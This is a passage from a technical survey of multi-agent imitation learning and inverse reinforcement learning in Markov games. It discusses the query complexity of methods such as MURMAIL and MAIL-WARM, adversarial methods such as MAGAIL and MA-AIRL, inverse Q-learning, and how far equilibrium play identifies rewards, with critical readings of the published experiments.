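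MAIL-WARM solves fewer reinforcement learning problems than MURMAIL because its artificial tasks don't depend on the current clone, so the learner solves them only once. However, the published count of expert queries covers only the games recorded after the warm-up. The expert also has to play during the warm-up, which by the paper's formulas adds on the order of $S^4A^2H^8/\varepsilon$ queries. This number grows more slowly than the published count as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but with 72 states, four actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is about 18 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms in both.

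### Generalising between states

All these methods treat each state as unrelated to the others, which rules out games with many states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) instead describes each state and action by a vector $\varphi(s,a)$ of $d$ features. It assumes that, when the other player follows the expert, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in these features. It also requires the expert to be a softmax policy whose scores are linear in the features, or a limit of such policies.

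Coverage then becomes a question about directions in feature space. Let $\Lambda$ be the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the recordings, and let $\bar\varphi$ be the average features a deviator meets against the expert. The feature-level coefficient is the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\bar\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\bar\varphi}$$

over deviations that are best responses to some policy in the learner's class. Suppose half the recorded features are $(1,0)$ and half are $(0,1)$. A deviation that leads only to an unrecorded state with features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ gives a value of 1, although its state-level ratio is infinite. If 99 per cent of the recordings are $(1,0)$ and a deviation leads only to $(0,1)$, the value is 10. Cloning's requirement grows with the square of the coefficient.

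Features that are the same everywhere would give the lowest possible coefficient, but they could not represent any game in which actions matter. Good features must leave out irrelevant differences between states and keep the relevant ones.

For cases where the coefficient is large, the paper proposes an explore-then-clone algorithm called LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC. One player again follows the expert. The other receives a bonus of $\sqrt{\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi}$ for features that the data cover poorly, where $\Lambda$ is computed from the games already played. This bonus replaces the separate task for every state. It shrinks as data accumulate, which pushes the player towards unfamiliar features. The learner records the expert's answers as it explores and clones them at the end, so the method has no separate warm-up.

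The table compares assumptions and sample and query counts, based on *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* and the papers by Tang and colleagues and by Freihaut and colleagues. The counts omit constants and logarithmic factors and use $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted games. $B$ bounds the size of the unknown weights in the linear model.

| Method | What it requires | Computing cost | Expert data for a Nash gap of order $\varepsilon$ |
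|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings with finite $\mathcal C_{\max}$ | Counting actions | $H^4SA\,\mathcal C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| MALICE | Recordings of every state, practice in the environment | Exponential in $S$ | No count |
| BLADES | Queryable expert | Exponential in $S$ | No count |
| MAIL-BRO | Queryable expert, best-response oracle | Polynomial, plus the oracle | $H^4SA^2/\varepsilon^4$ |
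| MURMAIL | Queryable expert | Polynomial, with new learning problems in every round | $H^{12}S^4A^5/\varepsilon^8$ |
| MAIL-WARM | Queryable expert | Polynomial, with $SH$ learning problems per player | $H^7S^3A^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC | Queryable expert, suitable features | Polynomial, with one exploration run per player | $H^7d^4B^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, changing $\varepsilon^{-8}$ to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ reduces that factor from 100 million to 100, but the other factors remain enormous. For 72 states, four actions and ten steps, the formulas give about $3\times10^{30}$ queries for MURMAIL and about $2\times10^{16}$ for MAIL-WARM. No experiment could make that many queries, yet both methods make progress on a game with 72 states and four actions. The formulas are useful for comparing how methods scale, but not for deciding how many queries to use in training.

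### Experiments on a grid, Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4

That game is a race on a 3-by-3 grid. Two players start on different squares, and the first to reach the top right corner wins 1 from the other. They can never share a square, which leaves 72 states. Freihaut and colleagues computed an equilibrium to serve as the expert, then compared cloning, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM over ten random seeds. Cloning's Nash gap levelled off above zero, even with more data. The other two methods' gaps kept falling with more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

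In a second version the expert mixed several equilibria, so the recordings covered more states. This lowered the clone's Nash gap but did not remove it. Freihaut and colleagues had earlier varied coverage in the same way in their own lower-bound game, where they could set the coefficient exactly. Cloning failed when the coefficient was infinite, but MURMAIL did not. When the coefficient was finite, cloning could reach a given Nash gap with less expert data than MURMAIL, so queries do not always reduce the amount of expert data needed.

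*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* tested three sets of features on the same grid. The first gave each of the 288 combinations of state and action its own feature, the second had 80 hand-designed features based on the similarity of states, and the third had 262 features from a linear neural network. Cloning fitted the recordings perfectly with all three, but only the network's features brought the Nash gap to zero. When the learner could query the expert, the first two sets also worked, and the gap fell faster with 80 features than with 288, as the theory predicts.

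For larger games, the paper replaces fixed features with the last layer of a neural network that the algorithm trains during exploration. In Tic-Tac-Toe, this version, DQN-Explore-BC, reduced the Nash gap, while cloning with a neural network did not. In both Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4, a perfect solver answered the queries.

Nobody can calculate the Nash gap exactly in Connect4, so the test there was how often the learned first player won. The first player can always force a win with perfect play. Against an opponent trained as an approximate best response, DQN-Explore-BC won 21 per cent of games and cloning won none. Against a solver with random errors, the results at five noise levels were:

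| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Solver, noise 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Solver, noise 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Solver, noise 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Exploration scored higher at every level, but a faithful copy of the solver would have scored 1.00 throughout. The better policy still won only 21 per cent of its games against an opponent trained to beat it, and a stronger best response might beat it more often. The high scores in the lower rows do not show that the policy is safe, because those opponents make mistakes and do not target its weaknesses.

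### Who can answer the queries

The most serious practical objection to these methods is that they need an equilibrium expert who can be queried at arbitrary positions. In the experiments, the expert was a computed equilibrium or a perfect solver. Someone who has such a solver already has the strong player that imitation was meant to provide, although they might still want to compress it into a faster program. The experiments therefore show that exploration finds the right positions to query, but not that a suitable expert is available.

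A human expert would be a poor substitute. MAIL-WARM requires the expert to play a very large number of complete games against an opponent whose moves make no sense. MURMAIL requires two independent answers in the same position, but a person would remember the first answer when giving the second. People may also play well in familiar positions but badly in the strange ones that exploration produces. Their policy is then not an equilibrium, and the clone inherits its weaknesses, as the middle bracket of the cloning proof shows.

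Starting games from unusual positions would make the recordings more varied, but it amounts to querying the expert, because the expert must then act in positions it would never have reached. Freihaut and colleagues suggest recording several different equilibria, but they consider this rarely realistic, and it was not enough on the grid.

Features that generalise are more promising, because they can make ordinary recordings sufficient. The network features on the grid did this without any queries. But one success on a game with 72 states is weak evidence, and there is no reliable method for finding such features. A developer cannot yet tell from the recordings whether the chosen features are good enough, because the coefficient depends on deviations the recordings do not show. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* lists estimating this coefficient as an open problem.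 It also proposes starting from an existing archive and querying the expert only as often as gaps in the archive require, but leaves the algorithm to later work.

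## Adversarial imitation with several agents

The guarantees so far come from games with few enough states to analyse. In larger games, where players move continuously and neural networks choose their actions, much of the experimental work uses adversarial imitation, in which a classifier supplies the missing reward.

### A classifier in place of a reward

In Ho and Ermon's single-agent method, $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward computed from $D$. A common choice, which *DecompGAIL* (2025) uses to simulate traffic, is

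$$r(s,a)=-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose a pair makes up 30 per cent of the expert's data and 10 per cent of the learner's. The best classifier outputs 0.75 for it, so the learner receives a reward of 1.39. If the shares are reversed, the output is 0.25 and the reward is only 0.29. The learner therefore shifts towards pairs that the expert produces more often than it does, and the classifier retrains on the new behaviour. Once the shares agree everywhere, every pair earns 0.69, so no action is rewarded more than another.

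### From Nash equilibrium to MAGAIL

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended this method to Markov games under the name MAGAIL. Their derivation starts from the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Let $v_i(s)$ be player $i$'s value in state $s$ under a joint policy $\pi^*$, and $q_i(s,a_i)$ the value of choosing $a_i$ there while the others follow $\pi^*$. The policies form an equilibrium from every starting state exactly when

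$$v_i(s)\ge q_i(s,a_i)\qquad\text{for all } i,\,s,\,a_i.$$

Reward inference needs a single quantity to maximise instead of a list of inequalities. Song and colleagues first rewrite the inequalities to cover sequences of $t$ actions, then give each one a weight, as in the method of Lagrange multipliers. They choose as weights the probabilities of the sequences when player $i$ follows some other policy $\pi_i$ and everyone else keeps to $\pi^*$. As $t$ grows, the weighted sum of violations tends to

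$$\sum_i\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i}}[r_i]-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r_i]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb E[r_i]$ stands for player $i$'s expected total reward. Each term is what player $i$ gains by switching alone from $\pi_i^*$ to $\pi_i$.

Reward inference then looks for rewards under which the experts would lose as much as possible by such switches. With a penalty $\psi$ on the rewards and an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$, the problem is

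$$\max_r\;-\psi(r)+\sum_i\mathbb E_{\pi^E}[r_i]-\max_\pi\sum_i\Big(\beta H_i(\pi_i)+\mathbb E_{\pi_i,\pi^E_{-i}}[r_i]\Big).$$

The last step is to find an equilibrium under the inferred rewards. If that equilibrium is unique and the penalty treats each player's reward separately, the two problems together reduce to matching occupancy measures:

$$\min_\pi\;\sum_i\Big(-\beta H_i(\pi_i)+\psi_i^*\big(\rho_{\pi_i,\pi^E_{-i}}-\rho_{\pi^E}\big)\Big).$$

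In this formula each learner plays alongside the other experts, who are not available during training. MAGAIL therefore lets the learners play with one another and matches $\rho_\pi$ to $\rho_{\pi^E}$ instead. It also drops the entropy bonus. With one classifier $D_i$ per player, the objective becomes

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\sum_i\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\big[\log D_i(s,a_i)\big]+\mathbb E_\pi\big[\log(1-D_i(s,a_i))\big]\Big).$$

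Song and colleagues prove that the experts' policies are the solution to both versions of the matching problem. But this can hold only in states the experts visit. The random clone in the crossing game also solves both versions, so the algorithm is still subject to the impossibility theorem for occupancy matching, even though its derivation starts from Nash equilibrium. The uniqueness assumption is also strong in competitive games, because a player who has to randomise has many best responses.

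Training starts from cloned policies. In each round, the learners play a batch of games, each classifier updates on these games and the recordings, and each policy takes a small step towards a higher classifier reward. During training, the estimate of an agent's return takes the other agents' actions as input, which reduces noise. But the finished policies need only their own agent's observations.

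### Three assumptions about how rewards are related

Song and colleagues built three versions of the classifier. The centralised version assumes that all agents share one reward, so it uses a single classifier for their joint behaviour. The decentralised version assumes nothing about how the agents' rewards are related and gives each agent its own classifier, which takes only that agent's observations and actions as input.

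The choice affects which errors the classifiers can detect. At the crossing with the unrecorded traffic light, each clone goes half the time, as its driver did, so separate classifiers cannot distinguish either clone's actions from its driver's. A classifier that receives both actions can detect that the two cars sometimes enter together. But a classifier that scores a whole scene may penalise a well-driven car because two other cars are behaving oddly. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) credits *DecompGAIL* with identifying irrelevant interactions as a source of failure in multi-agent imitation.

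The zero-sum version assumes $r_1=-r_2$ and uses a property of equilibrium experts. If $v$ is player 1's expected payoff, then

$$v(\pi_1^E,\pi_2)\;\ge\;v(\pi_1^E,\pi_2^E)\;\ge\;v(\pi_1,\pi_2^E).$$

The classifier therefore learns a reward for player 1 that is high when the expert player 1 plays against the learned player 2, and low when the learned player 1 plays against the expert player 2. The algorithm has only recordings of the experts, so it pairs their trajectories with learned ones. A recorded expert can't react to the learner, but the inequality assumes an expert who does. The inequality can also be uninformative. In the A-or-B game, every strategy earns player 1 exactly $\tfrac23$ against the equilibrium player 2, so the true payoffs would not distinguish a good copy of the expert from a bad one.

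### What MAGAIL achieved

The main tests used simple simulated worlds in which agents move around landmarks. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. With 400 recorded games of 50 steps each, the centralised version scored −15.30 and the decentralised one −15.55. The experts scored −13.50 and random play scored −128.13. Cloning scored −25.83, and single-agent adversarial imitation, which trained each agent among cloned partners, scored −18.76. With 100 games the ranking was the same, but even the centralised version scored only −46.66.

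In cooperative communication, one agent knows the target but can't move, so it must guide another that can. With 200 games, the centralised version scored −7.11, close to the experts' −6.22, while cloning still scored −10.00 with 400. The assumption of a shared reward was correct in both tasks, but with 400 games it improved the score by only about a quarter of a point over making no assumption.

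In a third cooperative task, walking robots carried a plank over bumpy ground, after experts had demonstrated on flat ground with a heavier load. With ten demonstrations, robots trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8 per cent of the time, and those trained by centralised MAGAIL failed 26.2 per cent of the time. MAGAIL probably did better because it practised in the new environment during training, which cloning does not do.

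The two competitive tasks were predator-prey, in which three slow predators chase a faster prey, and keep-away, in which an agent heads for one of two landmarks while an adversary, who doesn't know which, tries to block it. Each method learned from 100 games and then controlled one side while a clone controlled the other. The table gives the reward of the prey or the keep-away agent, so higher is better in the two columns where the method controls that side, and lower is better in the other two.

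| Method | As prey | As predators | As keep-away agent | As keep-away adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −93.20 | −93.20 | 24.22 | 24.22 |
| Single-agent adversarial | −90.55 | −93.71 | 26.22 | 24.04 |
| Centralised | −91.36 | −93.75 | 26.61 | 23.28 |
| Decentralised | −85.00 | −95.22 | 28.73 | 23.56 |
| Zero-sum | −89.40 | −95.48 | 27.80 | 23.19 |

Song and colleagues conclude that a suitable assumption about the rewards is important for good performance, but their results are too noisy to establish that. Each average covers 100 games, and rewards in predator-prey had standard deviations of 42 to 64. The largest difference in the table, 8.2 points between decentralised and cloned prey, is about one standard error. In keep-away, the decentralised agent scored 4.5 points more than the cloned one, or about 1.6 standard errors. The zero-sum version, whose assumption fits these tasks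 best, did not score higher than the decentralised one as prey or as the keep-away agent.

### Learning a reward as well with MA-AIRL

If MAGAIL succeeds, its classifiers output one half everywhere and contain no information about what the experts wanted. A year later, Yu and colleagues avoided this in MA-AIRL by building the learner's own action probability into the classifier:

$$D_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i}+\pi_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

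Only $f_i$ is learned here, because $\pi_i$ is already known. When the learner's policy matches the expert's, $D_i$ is still one half, but this now requires $f_i=\log\pi_i^E(a_i\mid s)$. If the expert chooses one action with probability 0.73 and another with probability 0.27, then $f_i$ is about 1 higher for the first, although $D_i$ is one half for both. The learner's reward is $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$, which simplifies to $f_i-\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$.

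An action can be likely because it pays now or because it leads to a good position. To separate the two, MA-AIRL writes $f_i$ as

$$f_i=g_i(s,a_i)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s)$$

and reports $g_i$ as the reward. In a long game the $h_i$ terms cancel along a trajectory except at the start, so they do not change which policy is best for any player.

The theory assumes that the experts play a logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium, in which players revise their actions in turn. Maximum likelihood would require the probability of each recorded joint action, and no formula gives it for this equilibrium. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each player's probability of its own action given the others' recorded actions:

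$$\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s).$$

For the joint action $(A,A)$ in the A-or-B game with $\lambda=1$, the factors are 0.88 for player 1 and 0.12 for player 2, and the product is about 0.105. The four products in this game add up to 0.63, so they are not probabilities. But each factor compares only one player's own actions, so it still takes little computation as players are added. Yu and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, maximising the pseudolikelihood leads to the same rewards as maximum likelihood, provided the data come from such an equilibrium.

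The published algorithm is less general than this theory because each classifier receives the state, its own agent's action and the next state, but not the other agents' actions. A reward of the form $g_i(s,a_i)$ cannot represent player 1's payoffs in the A-or-B game, where A is worth 2 or 0 depending on player 2's action. This limitation matters less when the state includes the agents' positions, as in the tasks Yu and colleagues used.

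Those tasks were cooperative navigation, cooperative communication and keep-away, with 200 expert games for each. In navigation, the experts scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5 and MAGAIL −52.8. In communication, all three scored within 0.1 of one another. In keep-away, the copies played against experts rather than clones. The expert agent earned −6.80 against the expert adversary, −6.92 against MAGAIL's adversary and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's. The reported spread between training runs was about 0.3.

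Yu and colleagues count the −7.37 as a success because a better adversary holds the agent to a lower reward. But at an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game, no replacement adversary could push the expert agent below its usual payoff. If the difference is more than noise and keep-away is close to zero-sum, the experts were not at equilibrium, and the copied adversary did better by playing differently from the expert it imitated.

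Yu and colleagues tested the learned rewards by comparing them with the true rewards of whole trajectories. The table gives the linear correlation, with the rank correlation in brackets.

| Task | MAGAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.556 (0.792) | 0.882 (0.934) |
| Cooperative communication | 0.612 (0.879) | 0.848 (0.936) |
| Keep-away, agent | 0.497 (0.424) | 0.720 (0.534) |
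| Keep-away, adversary | 0.392 (0.653) | 0.667 (0.907) |

During training in the navigation task, the correlation for MAGAIL started high and then fell sharply, as expected of a classifier that approaches one half everywhere, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. This is good evidence that MA-AIRL's classifier preserves information about rewards. The recovered rewards were less accurate in the competitive task, where a linear correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half the variation in the agent's true reward. Correlation also ignores scale, and a good match on sampled trajectories does not show that the reward would predict play under new rules or against a new opponent. Yu and colleagues did not retrain agents on the learned rewards in a changed game, which would have tested this.

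### Learning values without a classifier

Adversarial training can be unstable because policies and classifiers keep changing in response to each other. IQ-Learn (2021), a single-agent method, removes the classifier. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return of an action, and defines the policy as a logit response to $Q$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q(s,a)$ gives the reward.

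Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, extended this approach to several agents with a method called MAMQL. For each agent it learns a Q-function averaged over what the others do,

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big],\qquad \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\propto e^{\lambda\bar Q_i(s,a_i)}.$$

The policies then have the form of a quantal response equilibrium. Training minimises

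$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(s_0)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\phi\big(\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma V_i(s')\big)\Big],\qquad \phi(x)=x-\tfrac{x^2}{4},$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's value, including an entropy bonus. The second term raises the implied reward of recorded actions up to a limit. The first keeps values low overall, so the method cannot succeed by making every action look good.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three simulated games. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, but can earn six times as much for purple gems, which they must collect together. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup. In the third game, four cars drive through an intersection. The table shows average returns, with the Gems figures per agent.

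| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the experts in two games and earned just over half their return in Overcooked. In Gems, its agents picked up their own gems on the way to the purple ones, while agents trained by IQ-Learn with joint actions pursued only the purple ones. MAMQL needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for that version of IQ-Learn.

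The older scores for MA-AIRL are therefore a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, but its results here should also be read cautiously. It did worse than cloning in Gems and at the intersection, even though the original version started from cloned policies. The games may be too hard for it, or the baseline may have been poorly set up. The comparison with IQ-Learn is more informative because the two methods share most of their design.

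Haynam and colleagues report reward errors 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. But $\bar Q_i$ is the value function of the single-agent problem in which the other players are part of the environment, so it determines only the average of the rewards over their actions. If an opponent chooses A a third of the time, a payoff of 2 against A and 0 otherwise has the same average as a payoff of $\tfrac23$ against every action. MAMQL fits a full reward function to these averages, and a regularisation term selects among the reward functions that match them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly cautions that methods of this kind can reproduce expert-like behaviour without learning interpretable rewards.

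### Imitating the opponents

Imitation can also help a team that already knows its own reward. *Mimicking To Dominate* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) trains teams of agents to predict their opponents. The agents cannot observe their opponents' actions and can locate only nearby opponents, so the method treats an opponent's next state as its action and learns to predict it with a version of IQ-Learn. Each agent then receives the predicted next states as extra input when it chooses its own action.

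The team's policy keeps changing while the predictor learns, which alters the situations the opponents face. Bui and colleagues prove that if the team's policy changes by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best achievable value of the imitation objective changes by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$. The prediction problem therefore becomes stable once the team's policy stops changing.

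The method, IMAX-PPO, won 55 per cent of games on average across 15 StarCraft battles, compared with 35 per cent for MAPPO and 43 per cent for QMIX, two standard team-learning algorithms. In three football exercises it won 99 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for MAPPO and 9 per cent for QMIX. In the hardest version of a gold-mining game, it won 51 per cent against programs from the two top teams in an earlier competition.

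Bui and colleagues achieve these good results against opponents whose policies are fixed, and they acknowledge that learning could become unstable if opponents adapted during training. Their team is like the rock-paper-scissors player who has noticed that the opponent favors rock. The win rate measures how well the team exploits such habits, but not how much it would lose to an opponent who adapted to it.

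### What the scores leave untested

The imitation experiments with MAGAIL, MA-AIRL and MAMQL measured returns when copies play together, against clones or against experts. The random clone in the crossing game would score perfectly on all of these tests, although an opponent can exploit it by crossing. Haynam and colleagues state that MAMQL's policies empirically satisfy a generalised Nash equilibrium, but they measured returns, reward errors and differences from the expert's actions, which do not show whether an agent could gain by deviating.

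The copies may be more robust than this example suggests. The landmark tasks start from random positions, so the recordings cover many situations, and a neural network may generalise sensibly to others. But the reported scores don't show how robust the copies are. A direct test would freeze one side's learned policy and train a new opponent against it with the true reward, which the experimenters had in all of these simulators. The result would be a lower bound on exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might gain more.

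Whether the omission matters depends on the use. *MAAIP* (2023) adapts MAGAIL to make animated characters fight like recorded people, and the fight may only need to look right.

Traffic simulation is a harder case, even though drivers aren't trying to beat each other. An early method, PS-GAIL, made adversarial imitation practical for many cars by having them share policy parameters. The 2026 traffic survey describes a later problem, diversity collapse, in which all the simulated drivers come to behave alike. Symphony counters this by giving them distinct goals. The most fundamental problem the survey describes is counterfactual validity, which is whether simulated drivers would still react realistically in situations that did not occur in the recordings. Developers want these simulators for testing new driving software, and the car running that software is then the deviator. Simulated drivers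 that reproduce recorded traffic perfectly may still brake too late, or not at all, when that car cuts in front of them.

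## Which rewards are consistent with equilibrium play

A simulated driver with the right reward function could work out how to react when a car cuts in, even if nobody had recorded that manoeuvre. But many different reward functions usually fit the same recordings, even with unlimited recordings of an equilibrium, and some of them imply opposite reactions to a new opponent.

### The feasible reward set

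The feasible reward set contains all the reward functions under which the observed policies form an equilibrium. For Nash play, the analyst applies the usual equilibrium condition, but now knows the policies and has to find the rewards. It is enough to check one action at a time. Let $V_i^{\pi^E}(s)$ be player $i$'s expected return from state $s$ under the expert policies, and $q_i(s,a_i)$ the return if player $i$ first chooses $a_i$ there. The rewards are feasible exactly when all the actions a player uses do equally well and no unused action does better:

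$$q_i(s,a_i)=V_i^{\pi^E}(s)\ \text{ if } \pi_i^E(a_i\mid s)>0,\qquad q_i(s,a_i)\le V_i^{\pi^E}(s)\ \text{ if } \pi_i^E(a_i\mid s)=0.$$

These conditions are linear in the rewards, so a linear program can find feasible reward functions, and the average of any two is also feasible.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit formula for experts who always choose the same action in a given state. Feasible rewards then have the form

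$$r_i(s,a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,a),$$

where $V_i$ can be any function of the state. The penalty $A_i$ is zero for the experts' joint action and cannot be negative when player $i$ alone departs from it. When another player departs, $A_i$ can be any number, because player $i$'s incentives at the equilibrium don't depend on it. The published formula sets $A_i$ to zero in that case, which would rule out most of the rewards that Freihaut and Ramponi themselves call feasible in an example discussed below.

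### Sources of ambiguity

As with a single agent, any constant reward is feasible, and adding a constant to a feasible reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves it feasible.

In a one-shot general-sum game, the analyst can't rule out any bonus to player 1 that depends only on player 2's action. If a sponsor paid player 1 five units whenever player 2 chose A, player 1 would have no reason to act differently, because player 1 can't influence that choice. The analyst can rule out more of these bonuses in a zero-sum game, because player 1's bonus would be taken from player 2's reward, and player 2 would start to avoid A.

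Markov games also allow potential-based shaping, the kind of term that MA-AIRL separates from its reward. For any function $h$ of the state, the analyst can add

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

to $r_i(s,a)$ without making any policy better or worse relative to another. The free function $V_i$ in Freihaut and Ramponi's formula reflects this freedom.

Unvisited states add ambiguity. In the crossing game, an analyst might know that the game is zero-sum and that staying gives a reward of 0. The analyst can then infer from the recordings that at least one of L and R gives player 1 a reward of 0 or more, but not which one.

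A game can also have several equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi use the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. Both receive 3 if they both choose stag and 1 if they both choose hare, and both of these outcomes are equilibria. Otherwise they receive nothing. If the analyst only sees both hunters choose stag, the analyst can infer only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The payoffs when the partner chooses hare could be anything. Stag could be the best choice whatever the partner does, in which case both choosing hare would no longer be an equilibrium. Or both hunters could lose 10 when they both choose hare, so hare would be safe only if the partner chose stag.

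Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition, under which feasible rewards must support every equilibrium of the original game. They acknowledge that this definition is hard to use because finding even one equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game is computationally intractable. The analyst would also need to know equilibria that the players never played.

### Inverting the A-or-B game

Suppose the analyst knows that the A-or-B game is zero-sum, but not what it pays. Let $m_{AB}$ be player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, and so on. Both players choose A a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. Since each uses both actions, each must be indifferent between them:

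$$m_{AA}+2m_{AB}=m_{BA}+2m_{BB},\qquad m_{AA}+2m_{BA}=m_{AB}+2m_{BB}.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $m_{AB}=m_{BA}$, and either equation then gives $m_{AA}-m_{AB}=2(m_{BB}-m_{AB})$. The feasible payoffs are therefore

$$M=c\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+k\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

for any numbers $c$ and $k$. The analyst learns that matching on A matters twice as much as matching on B, but not the sign of $k$. With $k=1$, player 1 wants to match. With $k=-1$, player 1 wants to avoid a match and player 2 wants one. Both games have the same equilibrium, because an equation stays true when both sides change sign.

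If the analyst does not know that the game is zero-sum, each player has a separate payoff matrix, and only one equation restricts it. Both players could then receive 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, which would make them a team. Choosing A a third of the time is a Nash equilibrium of that game too, although it earns them only $\tfrac23$ each when they could have 2. The analyst therefore can't tell from exact Nash frequencies in this game whether the players are opponents or teammates.

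Logit play does reveal the sign of $k$ if the analyst already knows that the payoffs have the form above. The quantal response equations become

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda k(3q-1),\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q}=-\lambda k(3p-1).$$

For the play computed earlier with $\lambda=1$, where $p\approx0.522$ and $q\approx0.362$, the left sides of the two equations are about 0.087 and $-0.565$, and both equations give $\lambda k\approx1$. Since $\lambda$ is positive, $k is also positive, so player 1 wants to match. If the payoffs were reversed, the players would exchange roles, and player 1's probability would be 0.362 and player 2's would be 0.522.

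But logit play alone does not establish that form. For a zero-sum game with $m$ and $n$ actions, Liao and colleagues count $m+n-2$ equations, which makes two here, while four payoffs are unknown. With $\lambda=1$, the payoffs

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.30&1.17\\2.13&0\end{pmatrix}$$

produce almost the same probabilities of 0.52 and 0.36, although here player 1 wants to avoid a match. Liao and colleagues prove that the solution is unique exactly when the payoffs depend linearly on some number $d$ of unknown weights and the equations have rank $d$. If the analyst knows that a mismatch pays nothing, for example, only two payoffs remain:

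$$0.362\,m_{AA}-0.638\,m_{BB}=0.087,\qquad 0.522\,m_{AA}-0.478\,m_{BB}=0.565.$$

The solution is close to the true payoffs, 2 and 1. Larger games require more such knowledge, since a game with ten actions per player gives 18 equations for 100 payoffs.

### What noisy play adds

Freihaut and Ramponi suggest logit play as a remedy for the ambiguity in the Stag Hunt. They let the two hunters have rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1, so that they choose stag with probability 0.78 and 0.89. Let $x$ be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner chooses stag, and $y$ the advantage of hare over stag when the partner chooses hare. An analyst who knows both rationality parameters, and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, obtains

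$$0.89x-0.11y=2.58,\qquad 0.78x-0.22y=2.14.$$

The solution is $x\approx3$ and $y\approx1$, as in the real game. These values rule out both distorted versions of the Stag Hunt described above, but still allow a bonus that depends on the partner's choice. The method works only because one hunter is more careful than the other. If they were equally careful, they would choose stag equally often, and the two equations would be the same.

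This entropy regularisation doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium in general-sum games, although Freihaut and Ramponi present uniqueness as one of its main benefits. If both hunters have a rationality parameter of 5, the game has three logit equilibria, in which they choose stag with probability 0.008, 0.17 or almost 1. The equations for the payoffs hold at each equilibrium, so the analyst can still infer $x$ or $y$ if the other is known, but can't predict from the payoffs which equilibrium the hunters will reach. In the equilibrium where they almost always choose stag, each hunter chooses hare about once in three million rounds, so measuring the odds would take an enormous amount of data.

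In a Markov game, the corresponding equation for player 1 is

$$\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b)=\tfrac1\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{b,s'}\nu(b\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s').$$

For any choice of $V$, the analyst learns only the average reward of action $a$ over the opponent's actions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in zero-sum games the individual rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the reward is separable, meaning that $r(s,a,b)$ is the sum of a term for $a$ and a term for $b$. This assumption removes much of the strategic interaction, because in a one-shot separable game each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. The A-or-B game and rock-paper-scissors have no such actions, so they are not separable.

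### Estimating the set from samples

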